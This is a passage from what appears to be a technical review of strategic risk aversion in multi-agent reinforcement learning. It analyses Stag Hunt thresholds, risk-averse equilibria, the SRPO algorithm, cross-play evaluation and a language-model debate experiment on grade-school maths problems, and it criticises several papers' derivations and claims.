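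Caution can make cooperation harder when the game is repeated, although it has no effect on the choice in a single round. Suppose that each round counts nine-tenths as much as the round before, and that a player chooses between always defecting and cooperating until the partner first defects. Two conditional cooperators get 30 each in total, two defectors get 10 each, and when the two types meet the cooperator gets 9 and the defector 14. These are the payoffs of a Stag Hunt. A risk-neutral player should choose conditional cooperation if more than 6% of partners do, but with risk aversion the threshold rises to 16% at λ = 0.1 and 83% at λ = 0.5.

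### Agents that can mix

The Stag Hunt thresholds above apply to an agent that must choose either stag or hare. They also apply to an agent that can randomise between the two but is cautious about the outcome of its own randomising as well as its partner's choice, because mixing then never beats the better of the two actions. An agent that is cautious only about its partner's choice behaves differently, because it can hedge by randomising.

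If such an agent hunts stag with probability p, its average payoff is 2 + 3p when the partner hunts stag and 2 − 7p when the partner hunts hare. The gap between the two is 10p, so the adversary lowers the odds that the partner hunts stag from q/(1 − q) to

[q/(1 − q)] exp(−10λp).

The agent gains from raising p as long as the partner's distorted probability of hunting stag stays above 0.7, which corresponds to odds of 7/3. At p = 0 the adversary has nothing to damage and leaves the odds unchanged. The agent therefore starts to hunt some stag as soon as q passes 0.7, however cautious it is. It stops raising p when the distorted odds have fallen to 7/3, which gives

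p = [log(q/(1 − q)) − log(7/3)] / (10λ),

up to a maximum of 1. At q = 0.95 and λ = 0.5 this is 0.42. An agent that had to choose outright would hunt hare against the same partner. But the agent that can mix does not hunt stag all the time until q reaches 0.997, whereas the other agent would switch completely to stag at 0.98.

This hedging does not help two cautious agents that learn together. Suppose both start with the same probability of hunting stag, and each adjusts it in the direction that raises its own cautious value. At λ = 0.1, they reach mutual stag only if they start above about 0.84, compared with 0.80 for agents whose caution also covers their own randomness. At λ = 0.5, they have to start above 0.997. Each agent responds to a fairly reliable partner by hunting stag less often than the partner does, which makes it less reliable in turn.

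In the public good game, hedging makes the switch from contributing to not contributing gradual instead of abrupt. At λ = 1 and with no entropy reward, an agent that can mix always contributes when its partner contributes up to 60% of the time. Above 60%, the agent contributes less as its partner contributes more, and it stops contributing when the partner reaches 80%.

### A Stag Hunt on a grid

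Gonzales and colleagues tested cautious agents in a multi-step Stag Hunt. Two agents move around a 9-by-9 grid for 75 steps, pick up a stag or a hare, and receive a payoff when they meet and at least one of them chooses to interact. An agent carrying a hare gets 2 whichever animal the other carries. An agent carrying a stag gets 4 if the other also has a stag and 0 if the other has a hare. Both then return to a starting point empty-handed, so they can interact several times in an episode. Hares lie next to the starting points, while stags lie in the corners.

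After training, the less cautious pairs settled on stag, with a combined return of nearly 60 per episode, while the more cautious pairs settled on hare, with a combined return of about 20. The comparison of spreads predicts this direction, since stag has a spread of 4 and hare a spread of 0.

The paper defines τ so that a larger value means more caution, but its experiment most likely used the parameter the other way round. Pairs with τ of 0.5 or more hunted stag and those with τ of 0.05 or less hunted hare, yet the paper describes the second group as the more risk-averse. Under the paper's definition, agents with τ = 0.005 would be almost risk-neutral, and the result would contradict the theory. They should also then have behaved like the separate risk-neutral algorithm in the same experiment, but that algorithm settled on stag, as did one that computes Nash equilibria.

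Gonzales and colleagues also call mutual hare the risk-dominant equilibrium. But with payoffs of 4, 2 and 0, stag is worth 4q and hare 2, so the threshold for q is one half and the two equilibria tie. Any caution makes hare risk-dominant. The entropic threshold in this game is 1/(1 + exp(−2λ)), which is 0.55 at λ = 0.1 and 0.88 at λ = 1. The layout of the grid also favours hare, because fetching a stag takes longer. Hare may well be risk-dominant in the spatial game, then, even though it is not in the payoff table.

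The difference in returns is also larger than the payoffs alone can explain. Mutual hare gives half as much reward as mutual stag, but the cautious pairs received only about a third as much. They must have interacted less often or sometimes carried different animals. Hares are closer to the starting points, so one would have expected the hare hunters to interact more often.

In a further test, one partner's action was at random times replaced by a fixed one, such as always moving in the same direction.

 

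Gonzales and colleagues measured how much of its original return each pair kept as these disruptions became more frequent. The cautious pairs kept most of theirs at every level of disruption, while the pairs that hunted stag lost a large share. The cautious pairs' returns held up because they had settled on hare, which pays 2 whatever the partner carries, and so had given up the larger reward before the test began. A pair that starts with a return of 60 has to lose more than two-thirds of it to do worse than a pair that stays at 20.

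The experiment is limited evidence about independent learners, because its algorithm estimates both players' values for every joint action and computes an equilibrium between the players. An independent learner lacks the information to do this. Gonzales and colleagues also trained with a single random seed, so another run could have ended differently, especially for the pairs with intermediate levels of caution.

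### Loss aversion and envy

Some studies of independent learners report that attitudes related to risk aversion, but distinct from it, promote cooperation. Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2019), in *Loss aversion fosters coordination among independent reinforcement learners*, trained agents on two versions of a repeated game called the Battle of the Exes. In one version each player commits to a single choice, and in the other the players move through space and can change their minds on the way. The agents valued a reward less when it compared badly with the other player's. With this change, they cooperated sooner, and in some cases, such as the spatial version, they cooperated where they otherwise had not.

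In economics, loss aversion usually means that a loss relative to some reference point hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Here the reference point is the other player's reward, so the agent has to observe that reward, which a strictly independent learner does not. The comparison matters even when nothing is uncertain, whereas risk aversion has no effect on a sure payment.

Risk aversion and aversion to earning less than a partner can have opposite effects on cooperation. In the snowdrift game, risk aversion makes shovelling more attractive. But if a player deducts a quarter of any shortfall against its partner from its own payoff, shovelling becomes less attractive. A player who shovels alone gets 1 while the partner gets 5, so the deduction lowers its payoff to 0. That is no better than staying stuck, so defecting is now at least as good as shovelling, whatever the partner does.

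Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents a dislike of unequal rewards and found more cooperation in several games that unfold over time. They attribute part of the gain to the agents learning better how their present actions affect later outcomes. An agent that dislikes being ahead as well as behind can also prefer mutual cooperation to exploitation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If it deducts half of its lead, exploiting a cooperator is worth 2.5 instead of 5, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Risk aversion cannot do this, because it changes how an agent values a gamble but leaves each payoff unchanged.

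### The risk of a shared disaster

In the collective-risk dilemma, members of a group decide whether to give up part of their wealth to prevent a disaster. They prevent it if their total contributions reach a target. Otherwise, the disaster strikes with a given probability and destroys a share of each member's remaining wealth, whether or not that member contributed. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of language-model agents in this dilemma, notes that human groups reach the target mostly when the risk is high.

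Merhej, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation and Learning Dynamics under Wealth Inequality*, simulated populations of independent learners in the same dilemma. Their agents used the Roth–Erev rule, which makes an action more likely after it has given a high payoff and slows learning as experience grows. The simulations separate the actual probability of disaster from the probability each agent perceives. Differences in perceived risk and inequality of wealth could each reduce cooperation and increase the group's losses. Differences in perception increased inequality only when agents tended to meet others who perceived the risk as they did.

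Perceived risk is how likely an agent thinks the disaster is, while risk aversion is how much it dislikes a gamble whose probabilities it knows. A risk-neutral agent that overestimates the danger may contribute more than a risk-averse agent that judges it correctly. The study varies perceived risk but gives every agent the same attitude to risk, by setting utility equal to the logarithm of wealth.

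That logarithm is itself a form of caution, and whether it favours contributing depends on what the other members do. Suppose an agent can avert a possible loss of 70% of its wealth by giving up 10%, and its contribution decides whether the group reaches the target. With utility proportional to wealth, it should contribute if the disaster is more than 14% likely. With logarithmic utility, the threshold falls to about 9%, because contributing works like insurance. But if the target also requires someone else's contribution, an agent that contributes alone loses its 10% and still faces the disaster, so caution can discourage contributing when the agent is unsure of its partner.

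## What do equilibria between cautious players guarantee?

The thresholds in the last section describe how one cautious agent responds to a partner with known habits. When both players are cautious, each player's response changes what the other should do. Mazumdar and colleagues defined the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE) for this case. At least one RQE always exists, and learning algorithms can find one under certain conditions. However, an RQE need not be cooperative. In the Stag Hunt, if the players are cautious enough, the only RQE is for both to hunt hare.

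### The definition and its limits

Suppose that a player uses strategy x and its partner uses strategy y, where a strategy gives the probability of each action. Write U(x, p) for the player's average payoff against a partner who plays p. The player maximises

W(x, y) = min over p of { U(x, p) + KL(p, y)/λ } + εH(x),

where H(x) is the entropy of x. The minimum is the dual form from earlier, with the imaginary adversary in the partner's place, and the last term rewards randomness. A pair of strategies is an RQE if neither player can raise its own W by changing alone.

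The original definition allows any convex risk measure and many ways of rewarding randomness. One alternative to entropy is the log-barrier, the sum of the logarithms of the action probabilities. This sum falls without limit as any probability approaches zero, so it keeps players' strategies much further from deterministic than entropy does.

At extreme values of λ and ε, an RQE approaches older kinds of equilibrium. When both are near 0, it approaches a Nash equilibrium. When λ is near 0 and ε is fixed, it approaches a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995 to describe people who usually choose the better action but sometimes make mistakes. If λ grows without limit and ε then shrinks to 0, each player ends up with a security strategy, the one with the best worst-case payoff. The order of these two limits matters, because mutual stag remains an equilibrium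 at every λ if ε reaches 0 first.

### Why caution and randomness make an equilibrium easier to compute

Mazumdar and colleagues introduced the RQE largely because Nash equilibria are hard to compute. No known efficient method finds one in every game, even when there are only two players. A coarse correlated equilibrium is easier to find. It is a distribution over joint actions from which no player gains by committing in advance to a single action. No-regret learners, whose average shortfall against the best fixed action shrinks to zero as they play more rounds, approach this kind of equilibrium on average. But these equilibria can require players to coordinate their random choices, and can include actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

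Caution alone does not make equilibria easy to compute, and it can remove the structure that does. In a zero-sum game, equilibria are easy to compute because one player's gain is always the other's loss. Mazumdar and colleagues give an example of such a game in which two cautious players can both improve their cautious values at once. Randomness alone can make equilibria easy to compute, but the amount needed depends on the payoffs.

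The solution is to treat each adversary as a separate player, which turns the two-player game into a four-player one. Each original player plays against its own adversary, and the player's gain is the adversary's loss. The two pairs affect each other only because each adversary is penalized for departing from the other original player's strategy. Whether the larger game is easy to solve therefore depends on the penalties and the rewards for randomness, not on the payoffs of the original game.

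If the players are cautious and random enough, averaging each player's strategy in any coarse correlated equilibrium of the larger game gives an RQE of the original game. No-regret learners can therefore find an RQE without a central solver. They are not quite independent in the sense used here, because each adversary needs the partner's action probabilities to calculate its penalty.

The condition for two players is

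ε₁ε₂ ≥ ξ₁ξ₂,

where ξ₁ is the smallest multiple of the second player's randomness term that can offset the curvature of the first player's penalty. It falls as the first player becomes more cautious. For two common choices, KL divergence with a log-barrier and reversed KL divergence with entropy, ξ equals 1/λ. The condition becomes

ε₁ε₂λ₁λ₂ ≥ 1.

Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, weaken this condition to 16ε₁ε₂λ₁λ₂ > 1 for the same two choices. If both players have the same parameters, ελ only has to exceed 1/4, rather than be at least 1. They also prove that the RQE is then unique, which the original theorem does not guarantee.

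Neither version covers KL divergence combined with entropy. As the partner's probability of some action approaches zero, the curvature of the KL penalty grows faster than that of the entropy term, so no finite ξ is large enough. This gap matters because Qu, Zhang and colleagues use this combination, as do Gonzales and colleagues when they work out their bounds in detail.

Mazumdar and colleagues also compared the RQE with how people play. For 13 two-player games from earlier experiments, they found values of λ and ε that reproduce average play to within 1%, and these values satisfy their condition. The condition therefore does not exclude realistic behaviour, but the close fit is a weak test of the theory. The games are versions of matching pennies, so average play in each is described by just two probabilities, while the model has four adjustable parameters, two for each player.

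### Learning an equilibrium over many steps

In a Markov game with no fixed end, later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ for each step. Most practical agents use stationary policies, which give the same action probabilities whenever the same state recurs. Stationary Nash equilibria and stationary coarse correlated equilibria are both intractable to compute in general.

Zhang and Mazumdar look for a stationary RQE with an actor-critic method. The critic estimates what each joint action is worth in each situation, and the actor uses these estimates to change the policy. The estimates for each situation form the payoff table of a one-step game. The method moves the players and their adversaries slightly towards that game's RQE, then updates the critic with the results.

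The actor takes larger steps than the critic, the reverse of most actor-critic methods, so the policies stay close to the RQE of the current payoff table while the table changes slowly. If the update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor, the estimates settle on a single solution. With small constant steps, the expected squared distance from the equilibrium falls geometrically to a level proportional to the critic's step size. It falls to zero if the steps instead shrink at a suitable rate.

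Zhang and Mazumdar believe that this is the first proof of global convergence to stationary equilibria in discounted games that makes no extra assumptions about the game's structure. The proof does require the one-step games to satisfy a stronger version of the condition above, which KL divergence with a log-barrier can meet but reversed KL with entropy cannot. It also assumes that all the players follow this method and that training keeps visiting every situation and trying every action. For KL divergence with a log-barrier, Zhang and Mazumdar prove the contraction only when γ is below some threshold, so the result does not cover agents that give enough weight to the distant future.

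An example shows how caution changes an equilibrium. An inspector decides whether to audit, and an inspectee decides whether to comply. The inspectee gets 3 for complying, 5 for breaking the rules without an audit, and 0 for breaking them with one. If the inspectee breaks the rules, the inspector gets −3 for auditing and −5 for not auditing. If the inspectee complies, the inspector gets 0 for auditing and 3 for not auditing. In the only Nash equilibrium, the inspector audits 40% of the time and the inspectee breaks the rules 60% of the time.

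Ordinary gradient learning did not converge in this game, but with ε = 0.2 it did, and it converged faster at higher λ. When the players were more cautious, the inspectee complied more and the inspector audited less. The inspector audited less, even though auditing is its safer action, because a cautious inspectee needs less threat of an audit to comply. At the equilibrium with λ = 0.1 and no reward for randomness, the inspector audits 35% of the time and the inspectee breaks the rules 45% of the time.

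In a grid world where agents could cooperate for a medium reward or try to exploit a cooperator for a high one, rewards varied much less across ten cautious training runs than across ten risk-neutral ones. In a game where two chasers pursue a runner with a fixed policy, the cautious method averaged a reward of 36.7 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7. MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, averaged 35.5, with a standard deviation of 4.9. These results support the claim that caution makes training more consistent, but not that it raises the final reward by much. Some experiments used parameters that don't meet the theorem's condition, so they don't test the theorem directly.

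### A regret bound for large games

Gonzales and colleagues prove a different kind of result for games with too many situations to list, assuming that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. Their algorithm plays K episodes of H steps each. It estimates the value of joint actions from past episodes, adds a bonus where data are scarce, and computes an approximate RQE at every step.

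They measure regret by asking, after each episode, how much any player could have gained in cautious value by switching to its best reply. Adding up the largest such gain from every episode gives a total that, apart from logarithmic factors, is at most of order

L B √(K d³ H³) + KH × (approximation errors).

L measures how much the agents' caution about the environment magnifies errors, and B is the largest possible value of an episode. Average regret per episode therefore falls as 1/√K until only the approximation errors are left. The bound depends on the number of features rather than the number of situations.

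More randomness (a larger ε) loosens the bound, because B = H(1 + ε log A) when each player has A actions. With five actions, B is 1.16H at ε = 0.1 and 2.61H at ε = 1. More caution (a larger λ) reduces the error from an inexact equilibrium solver. For a given solver accuracy, this error is proportional to 1/√λ.

Low regret means that no player could gain much by changing strategy alone, but the players may still be at a poor equilibrium. A pair that settles on the mutual-hare RQE in the Stag Hunt has no regret, even though both would be better off if they both hunted stag.

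### When small errors in the payoffs matter

Learners estimate payoffs from limited data, so an equilibrium that changes abruptly with the payoffs is hard to learn. Gonzales and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two players get 1 each if both choose A, α each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. A rule that selects the better one switches from A to B as α passes 1, so when α is near 1, a tiny error in estimating it can change both players' strategies.

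They claim that an RQE has no such jumps. According to their theorem, the change in the equilibrium strategies is at most a constant times the largest change in the estimated payoffs, and the constant shrinks with more caution or more randomness. The argument requires a unique RQE, and they say uniqueness holds "by construction", but it does not always hold, even in their own example.

With α = 1, ε = 0.05, λ = 10, KL divergence and entropy, there is an RQE in which both players nearly always choose A, and each chooses B about twice in a billion rounds. The adversary raises the odds of B about 22,000-fold, but B is still so unlikely that A remains the better choice. In a second RQE both players nearly always choose B, and in a third they each toss a coin. A rule that selects the better equilibrium therefore still jumps from A to B as α passes 1. The example satisfies the inequality 16ε₁ε₂λ₁λ₂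 > 1, but this does not guarantee a unique RQE here, because Zhang and Mazumdar prove uniqueness for other combinations of penalty and randomness.

In this game, enough caution makes the RQE unique. Once λ passes about 15, the only RQE is for each player to toss a coin. But the players then match only half the time and get 0.5 each on average, instead of nearly 1. The equilibrium is no longer sensitive to small errors in α because the players have stopped coordinating.

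The claim about how caution affects the constant is also too general. If a player's payoffs do not depend on its partner, λ has no effect on the player's strategy and so cannot make it less sensitive to errors. Under the stronger version of their uniqueness condition, Zhang and Mazumdar prove their own smoothness result, which limits how far the RQE can move when the payoffs change. For KL divergence with a log-barrier, this result avoids the problem in the example above.

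### Two robots pushing an object

Qu, Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about cooperation. The first shows that the expected shared reward rises steadily with λ in games where players choose how much effort to make. In these games, the shared reward depends on the players' total effort and peaks at some target, and each player also incurs a private penalty that grows with the square of its own effort.

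In one example, two robots push an object towards a target at distance 1. If they push with forces a and b, each receives −½(a + b − 1)². The first robot also loses ½a² for its effort, and the second loses ½b². A risk-neutral robot pushes harder until the added effort penalty equals its gain from reducing the shortfall. Each therefore pushes with an average force of m = 1/3, and together they move the object only two-thirds of the way. Both would do better at m = 0.4, but neither takes into account that its effort also helps the other.

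Caution raises the force through the adversary. At an RQE, each robot's force varies around m with a variance of ε/2. The adversary exploits this variation to make the expected shortfall look larger by a factor of 1/(1 − λε/2). Each robot's best average force equals the shortfall it prepares for, so

m = (1 − 2m) / (1 − λε/2), which gives m = 1/(3 − λε/2).

The paper's main text has 1/(3 − λε), but the equations in its appendix give the formula here. The main-text version would also contradict the theorem, because the robots would overshoot the target once λε passed 1, after which the shared reward would fall.

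| λε | Average force m | Shared reward | Each robot's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | −0.056 | −0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.364 | −0.037 | −0.103 |
| 1 | 0.400 | −0.020 | −0.100 |
| 1.5 | 0.444 | −0.006 | −0.105 |
| Approaching 2 | 0.500 | 0 | −0.125 |

The table includes only the effect of the average forces. The shared reward rises throughout, as the theorem states, but each robot's own payoff peaks at λε = 1. At that point, the real shortfall is 0.2 but the robots prepare for 0.4, so they push exactly as hard as is best for both. Above λε = 1 they push too hard, and above about 1.7 each robot is worse off than it was without caution. At λε = 2 and above, the adversary can make the loss infinitely large, and the theorem no longer applies.

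Qu, Zhang and colleagues call this result a "free lunch" because some caution improves performance instead of reducing it. It does so relative to risk-neutral robots that are equally random, but the randomness itself lowers each robot's payoff by 3ε/4. At ε = 1, the value in their figure, the loss is 0.75, while caution adds at most 0.011. Cautious robots do better than a Nash equilibrium without randomness only if ε is below about 0.015, and the best level of caution, λ, is then nearly 70 or more.

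The theorem also depends on one robot's effort being a substitute for the other's. When the adversary reduces the partner's expected force, the robot has more reason to push. In the Stag Hunt, an unreliable partner gives a hunter less reason to hunt stag, so the theorem does not apply. Its uniqueness claim covers only equilibria in which the players' efforts follow normal distributions, and other equilibria may exist.

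### Equal effort in finite games

The second theorem of Qu, Zhang and colleagues concerns free-riding in games with two players and a finite number of actions. Both players receive the same shared reward, which does not depend on who did what, and each has a private cost for its own action. The degree of free-riding, δ, is the difference between the two players' average private costs. The theorem states that no RQE has free-riding above δ if

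λ > C/δ²,

where C depends on the game and on ε. As in the public good game, a free-rider has most to lose if its partner stops working, so caution makes it do more of the work itself.

The proof compares each player with one that prepares for the worst possible partner. The partner's randomness limits the penalty the adversary can incur, so the cautious value gets close to the worst-case value as λ grows. With the entropy reward included, only one strategy maximizes the worst-case value. The game is symmetric, so that strategy is the same for both players, and both must end up near it. The argument does not require this shared strategy to involve much effort.

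The theorem also rules out free-riding only at values of λ far above the one where it actually ends. In the public good game where one contributor is enough, with ε = 0.2, the paper's formula gives C ≈ 2.5, but the last step of the derivation drops a factor of 1/ε, and restoring it gives C ≈ 12. Without caution, the free-riding pair contribute 88% and 20% of the time, so their average costs differ by 0.27. The corrected theorem rules out a difference that large only when λ exceeds about 170, but in the numerical solution in the last section, the unequal equilibria disappear at λ ≈ 0.83.

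This second theorem applies to the Stag Hunt. Each player's payoff equals a shared reward, which is 12 if both hunt stag and 2 otherwise, minus a cost of 7 if that player hunts stag. Two players who both hunt hare have equal costs, so there is no free-riding in the theorem's sense.

With ε = 0.2 and the KL and entropy terms from the definition, there is an RQE close to mutual stag until λ reaches about 1.01. Above that value, only mutual hare remains, and each player gets 2 instead of nearly 5.

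The same thing happens where Zhang and Mazumdar's uniqueness theorem applies. With KL divergence, a log-barrier, λ = 0.6 and ε = 0.5, the Stag Hunt has exactly one RQE. Each player then hunts stag about 7% of the time and gets 1.55 on average, less than the 2 it would get by always hunting hare.

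## Does training against a worst-case partner help with partners never met before?

An agent that trains with one partner learns to rely on that partner's habits, which may be of little use with anyone else. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that scored 240 with its training partner in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The researchers found another partner with which it scored only 4.6. The agent relied on the two cooks walking around each other clockwise, but the new partner walked anticlockwise.

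Cross-play is the usual test for this weakness. Researchers repeat the same training from different random starting points, then pair agents from different runs without further learning. For two runs A and B, the cross-play score is the average of the scores from pairing A's first player with B's second and B's first player with A's second. In self-play, each agent plays with the partner it trained with. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) pointed out that most research on the cooperative card game Hanabi had reported only self-play scores.

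One way to prepare an agent for any partner is to train it against the worst possible one. This works in competitive games, but in cooperative games it can leave the agent with nothing to learn.

### Why an unrestricted adversary ruins cooperation

M3DDPG, an early algorithm of this kind, gives each agent a critic Q that estimates values from the actions of all the agents. Each agent then solves

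max over its own policy of { min over the others' actions of Q(own action, others' actions) }.

According to *A Survey and Critique of Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), M3DDPG was designed to learn a policy that performs well even against strategies it never met in training. The other agents' worst-case actions are too hard to compute exactly, so M3DDPG moves their actions a single gradient step in the direction that lowers the agent's Q. This finds only a bad case close to their current behaviour. *ROMAX* (2021) warns that the true minimum of Q can be lower, so the agent may still do badly against an opponent with a very different strategy.

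The method had the opposite problem in cooperative tasks, where it was too cautious. *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) noted that M3DDPG improved results only in adversarial tasks. Experiments in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies* (2019) showed that it could be too pessimistic when the agents' interests partly or fully coincide.

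Lauffer and colleagues describe a more basic failure, which they call self-sabotage. In their example, an agent chooses between actions A and B, each of which suits a different action of its partner. The partner can also play E, which gives both players −1 whatever the agent does. An adversary that minimises the agent's reward always plays E, so the agent learns nothing about when to choose A or B. A real teammate would never play E, because the teammate would also get −1. The same thing happened in a grid game that rewards two agents for collecting coins of the same colour. Plain adversarial training ended with a reward of 0, because the adversary collected no coins.

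Their remedy is to require the adversary to be rational, meaning that its policy must be a best reply to at least one policy the agent could play. This rules out E, and the agent then does best by mixing A and B equally, which guarantees it an average of 0.5. To enforce the rule, the algorithm trains the adversary only to score well with a separate partner, called a manipulator. The manipulator calculates how the adversary will learn and behaves so that the adversary's next updates make it a bad partner for the agent.

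With this change, adversarial training in the coin game reached a reward of 0.65. The resulting agents scored 0.72 against an attacker chosen to do well with another agent but badly with them, while agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 0.16. But against a second kind of rational attacker, the self-play agents scored slightly higher, at 0.96 compared with 0.88.

In the Stag Hunt, an agent trained against a rational adversary can still become too cautious. Hunting hare is the best reply to a partner who hunts hare, so a rational adversary may hunt hare, and the agent then learns to hunt hare too.

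### How SRPO limits the adversary

Qu, Zhang and colleagues instead limit the adversary with the KL penalty from their definition of strategic risk aversion. In their algorithm, Strategically Risk-averse Policy Optimization (SRPO), each agent trains against an adversary of its own. Write θ for the agent's policy, φ for its adversary's policy and π for the real partner's current policy. The two objectives are

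agent: maximise L(θ, φ) + εH(θ),

adversary: minimise L(θ, φ) + KL(φ, π)/λ.

Here H is entropy and L is the objective from PPO. For each action taken, PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and stops rewarding changes that take this ratio outside a narrow band around 1. When the adversary updates, the ratio is computed for the adversary's own actions.

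One round of training has four steps:

1. The agent plays a batch of steps with its adversary in the partner's place.
2. A critic uses these games to estimate the advantage of each action.
3. The agent and the adversary each take gradient steps on their own objectives, and the critic updates its estimates.
4. The partner does the same with an adversary of its own, and the next round begins.

The two real agents therefore never play each other during training. Only the KL penalty connects them, by pulling each adversary towards the other agent's latest policy. Like the no-regret learners in the last section, SRPO agents need each other's action probabilities during training but not when they act afterwards.

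The agent's objective leaves out the KL penalty. This makes no difference in a single-round game, because the agent's action cannot change the penalty. In a longer game, the agent's actions affect which situations arise later, and therefore how much penalty the adversary incurs. The value functions in the appendix of Qu, Zhang and colleagues include this effect, but the algorithm as written omits it and so only approximates the theory.

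Training a separate adversary for every player would take a lot of computation in a larger team. For four-player Hanabi, SRPO instead trains one policy shared by all the players and a single adversary, which replaces one randomly chosen player in each game.

The settings differed greatly between tasks:

| Task | Runs per method | λ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overcooked gridworld** | 30 | 10 | 0.1 |
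| **Tag** | 30 | 10 | 0.01 |
| **Hanabi** | 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| **Language-model debate** | not reported | 10 | 0 |

An adversary that fully optimised its objective would multiply the real partner's odds of choosing one action over another by exp(λ) for each extra unit of harm the first action does to the agent. At λ = 10 that factor is about 22,000, so the penalty barely restrains the adversary. At λ = 0.01 it is about 1.01, so the adversary behaves almost exactly like the real partner.

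### A kitchen, a chase and a card game

Qu, Zhang and colleagues compared SRPO with independent PPO, in which each agent runs PPO on its own. Both methods had the same number of interactions with the environment.

Their Overcooked gridworld is a simplified 5-by-5 kitchen with two sources of onions and a pot in the centre. Both agents receive 1 when either picks up an onion and 10 when either puts one in the pot. Each agent loses 0.2 for every move and 2 for a collision. Independent PPO always produced one agent that did the work and another that mostly stood still, so some cross-play pairs consisted of two idle agents and scored badly. With SRPO, both agents worked, scored higher than the PPO pairs in training, and scored almost as well in cross-play. The idleness disappeared once λ passed a threshold, and SRPO outperformed PPO over several orders of magnitude of λ.

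This agrees with the prediction for games in which one contributor is enough, but the idle agents may not have been free-riding in the theorem's sense. By the time an onion is in the pot, it has earned each agent a total of 11, while even a ten-move trip reduces the carrier's reward by only 2. Unless the working partner already collected nearly every onion, an idle agent could have raised its own reward by helping. More likely, early collisions taught it to keep still, and it then never learned to carry onions. Training with an adversary that stops working would correct this too, because the agent could then earn a reward only by working. If that is what happened, SRPO fixed a failure of learning, which is useful but does not test the theorem.

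In Tag, as in the chase game of the last section, two chasers pursue a runner with a fixed policy and share a reward when either touches it. SRPO scored slightly lower than independent PPO in training, but its score hardly changed when chasers from different runs played together, and it also held up better against a new runner. Independent PPO's score fell sharply in both tests. Qu, Zhang and colleagues again attribute the fall to free-riding, but chasing has no private cost here, so an idle chaser gains nothing by leaving the work to its partner.

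In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and must give each other hints to play the cards in the right order. Trained pairs often develop private codes that new partners cannot follow. The experiments used a small version with three colours and three ranks, where the highest possible score is 9. In the four-player test, two players used the policy from one run and two used the policy from another. Both methods' scores fell, but SRPO's fell less than independent PPO's.

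This result is hard to credit to caution, because at λ = 0.01 even a difference of 9 points would change the odds of the adversary's actions by only 9%. The adversary is a separate neural network and probably copies its teammates imperfectly, which might make private codes harder to establish even if the adversary were not trained to lower the score. Testing a version of SRPO in which the adversary only imitates the partner would show how much of the gain comes from imperfect copying.

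None of the three games resembles a Stag Hunt. In a Stag Hunt, the settings used in the kitchen game would make both players hunting hare the only RQE. Agents that learned to play this equilibrium would do well in cross-play, because agents from every run would have learned the same safe action.

### Debates between language models

The last experiment used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. Two language models answered each question separately, then revised their answers twice after seeing what both had written. Qu, Zhang and colleagues trained four Qwen models, with 0.5, 0.6, 3 and 4 billion parameters, and paired models of different sizes trained with the same method. A problem counted as solved only if both models gave the right final answer.

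| Pair (billions of parameters) | Independent PPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5 and 0.6** | 0.605 | 0.622 |
| **0.5 and 3** | 0.651 | 0.686 |
| **0.5 and 4** | 0.846 | 0.873 |
| **0.6 and 3** | 0.573 | 0.616 |
| **0.6 and 4** | 0.711 | 0.848 |
| **3 and 4** | 0.709 | 0.732 |

SRPO was ahead in all six pairs. The largest gain was 13.7 percentage points, and the other five averaged 2.9. The tables have no error bars, and the paper doesn't state the number of training runs. If the test used all 1,319 questions in GSM8K's test set, random variation in the choice of questions alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.3 points. Differences between training runs would add to this. The smallest gains could therefore be noise, though chance is less likely to have put SRPO ahead in every pair.

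Joint accuracy also rewards a weak model for copying a strong one. The 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 0.873 with the 4-billion model, higher than the 3-billion model reached with the same partner. But the 0.5-billion model's own accuracy was only 0.405 when its partner was an untrained 1-billion-parameter Llama model, so it must have got many of its answers from the 4-billion model.

The test with the Llama model is a better measure of robustness, because it counts only the trained model's answers and the partner is often wrong. SRPO raised accuracy from 0.378 to 0.405 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, from 0.587 to 0.671 for the 0.6-billion, from 0.552 to 0.632 for the 3-billion and from 0.901 to 0.917 for the 4-billion. During training, SRPO changed the accuracy of the answers the models gave after the debate, but not of those they gave before it. This suggests that the models became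 better at handling a partner's mistakes rather than at maths.

### How much the cross-play results prove

Independent PPO was the only baseline in all four experiments. Qu, Zhang and colleagues argue that training with a varied population of partners is resource-intensive and depends on choices specific to each task, but they did not run such a method. They also did not test an adversary without the KL penalty, so the claim that the penalty stabilises training lacks direct evidence. SRPO succeeded in the kitchen over a wide range of λ, which suggests that the exact strength of the penalty matters little there.

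Cross-play tables also contain fewer independent results than entries. Thirty runs give 870 ordered pairs of different runs, but each run appears in 58 of them, so one odd run can change all of those results. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, explain that the usual error estimate wrongly treats the entries as independent. They recommend using each run in only one pair, which would leave 15 independent results. They still use the usual estimate for their main Hanabi results because the extra training runs would have taken too long.

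A high cross-play score within one method can also mean that all its runs learned the same behaviour. In one Overcooked kitchen, Lauffer and colleagues trained two groups of self-play agents with different entropy weights. Agents within a group often worked well together, but the two groups were completely incompatible. The stronger evidence for SRPO is therefore that its agents also did better with partners trained by independent PPO, including idle ones.

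All these partners were new to the agents, but both the partners' and the agents' policies were fixed. The experiments therefore measure how well a trained policy generalises, not whether an agent can adapt to a partner or keep cooperating with one that is still learning.

### More randomness as a rival explanation

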